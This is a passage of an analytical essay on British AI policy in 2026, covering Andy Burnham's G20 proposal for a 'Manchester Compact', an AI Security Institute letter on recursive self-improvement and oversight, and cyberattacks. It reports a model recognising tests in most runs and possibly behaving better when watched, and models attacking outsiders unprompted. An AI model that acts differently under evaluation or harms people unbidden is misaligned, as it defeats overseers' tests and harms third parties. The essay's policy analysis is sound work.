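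Britain had not signed the Finnish-led declaration by 22 September, when Wingate (2026), in *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*, reported calls for it to do so. On the same day Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported that Burnham would instead use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a global agreement, with Britain as an honest broker. The two decisions may be connected, since a country that wants to bring the United States into a deal has some reason not to join a group that the United States has stayed out of, though Burnham does not seem to have given that as his reason.

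Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argued in October that other middle powers increasingly saw the need to cooperate and that Britain should help them. Liz Kendall had described the same approach in April. It is slightly at odds with a plan that depends on the two largest powers.

### The letter of 29 November

Burnham's tone changed at the end of November. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), warned him about companies that use AI to build their next models. If AI did all of this work without people, the result would be what researchers call recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds a more capable successor and people have less and less part in the process. The institute's *Technical primer* adds that people still set research priorities and choose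 which ideas to pursue, and that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

In the letter's main conclusion, the directors wrote that they believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They saw no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques would be enough for much more capable systems. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports some of the directors' figures. Anthropic estimated that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. When the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the model suspected in 85% of runs that it was being tested. That is a serious problem for any agreement based on tests, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than afterwards.

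On 30 November, Burnham read parts of the letter aloud to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, and added that the prospect of recursive self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". The transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) shows that these words were his own. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), a Reuters report, attributed them to the institute, so a cautious sentence had become more alarming within hours, as had happened with Cooper's essay.

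As a further reason, he told the committee about a cyberattack that had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline the week before. Its speed and nature suggested to him that the attackers had used AI. Organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined, although some of the rise may come from victims being better at recognising such attacks or more willing to report them.

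Woollacott (2026) reports in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that the institute had also found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months, and by February every five months or less. If it doubled every five months, models would be handling tasks about five times as long by the time G20 leaders meet in November 2027. Burnham conceded that the world could not wait until then to act.

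### The Manchester Compact

Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI at that summit. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails for it:

- **Control.** AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- **Transparency.** Developers tell governments and the public about the risks they know of, and report incidents quickly.
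- **Independent checks.** Outside experts can verify that developers are managing the risks. Burnham told MPs that these experts might work inside the AI laboratories.
- **AI for good.** Developers build AI for purposes such as science and medicine, and keep it away from "bad actors".

The compact is still a proposal. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The second and third guardrails are the most practical, since incident reports and outside tests don't require a country to give up any lead over its rivals. The first, that AI must always do what people want, would be by far the most demanding if governments took it literally. The institute's directors told Burnham that nobody knows how to make sure a model consistently acts as its developers intend, so a strict rule might forbid models that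 companies already sell.

Burnham made firmer promises at home. He will chair a new cabinet committee on AI, and the Budget provided £500 million to test frontier AI and defend against cyberattacks. A bill already before Parliament would require essential services such as hospitals and water companies to report serious attacks within 24 hours. These measures will have legal force or funding, but they mostly protect the targets of an attack and do not limit what a developer may build.

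The government has been slower to regulate AI than its manifesto suggested. In 2024 Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* notes. In September, a parliamentary committee on human rights called for a comprehensive AI law. The government replied on 20 November by stressing the role of existing regulators. Ten days later, after receiving the institute's letter, Burnham said that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), and the government has given no timetable for one.

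This order is defensible, because most leading developers are American and a British law might push them to release models elsewhere first. But Burnham is asking other governments to back independent checks that Britain does not require by law. If Anthropic did withhold a model from British testers in September, his November announcements would not compel it to hand over the next one.

### From hostile people to uncontrolled systems

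Cooper warned about criminals, terrorists and hostile states using AI against countries like Britain. Burnham's core principle is that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". The danger he describes comes from the technology itself and from companies that develop it faster than they can understand it. Cooper's concern remains in one part of the fourth guardrail, the promise to keep AI from bad actors.

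The change follows evidence that emerged over the summer. When Cooper wrote, the best-known danger was that hackers might misuse a model. By December, several companies had watched their own models attack outsiders without being told to. Burnham said it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown as an issue since he took office, and the companies themselves had told him that somebody needed to intervene. His office's statement mentions neither Cooper nor Hiroshima, and there is no sign that her essay influenced the new policy. But her forecast that AI would dominate foreign policy within two years looks more plausible than it did in July.

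But Burnham's examples do not always match his principle. People seem to have used AI to carry out the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which is the kind of misuse Cooper had feared. Better cyber defences would help against such an attack, but a rule that humans must stay in control would not, because the attackers were in control.

The phrase "human control" is useful in diplomacy because nearly everyone accepts it. China used it after Shenzhen, the Finnish-led group put control in the title of its declaration, and Burnham borrowed the word "guardrails" from Trump. No government wants to lose control of its own AI, so a rule against that is easier to agree on than a rule about keeping AI out of the wrong hands, which London and Beijing might each take to mean the other's. But governments may agree mostly on the wording. A person who approves a hundred AI decisions an hour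 is formally in control, and nobody has yet proposed a shared test for when control is real.

### Is prevention under way?

In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, published by Chatham House in December, Krasodomski (2026) is cautiously hopeful. He thinks Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on guardrails against the loss of control of AI, but that it needs the support of the United States and China. Its emphasis is more optimistic than that of the paper he co-wrote in March. The G20 includes both powers and helped to coordinate the response to the financial crisis, but it works by consensus and its declarations are not legally binding. Trump's speech in September suggests that Washington would block anything that looked like global control.

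A supporter of Cooper could point to how much happened between late July and the end of September. Without any deaths to force the issue, 26 countries called for mandatory testing, the home government of six leading companies extracted safety commitments, and the two main rivals agreed to talk about incidents. OpenAI twice stopped part of its work. Warnings therefore moved governments to act before a catastrophe, and in the Finnish case the governments said so.

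Still, none of these international agreements limits what a company may train or release. They contain promises to hold talks, share warnings, hire auditors and support rules that would apply to others. Wilkinson and colleagues doubted that great powers would accept binding limits before a crisis, and so far the evidence supports them. They never denied that governments could make promises like these.

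The nearest nuclear parallel may be the years after the Three Mile Island accident, which frightened people without causing a catastrophe. The voluntary measures that followed did not prevent Chernobyl seven years later in the Soviet Union, which had a different reactor design and a habit of secrecy. But they gave diplomats a head start on the treaties they agreed after Chernobyl. The promises made in 2026 could likewise prevent some accidents and serve as a first draft of a treaty if a worse accident happens.

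That is less than Cooper asked for, and it depends on the worse accident being recoverable. Over the next few months, outsiders can judge how seriously governments and companies take their promises by whether the G20 takes up the British standards in Miami and whether the six American companies have hired their auditors by December 31. The published deadlines do not cover what happens if an auditor objects to a model and the company wants to release it anyway.
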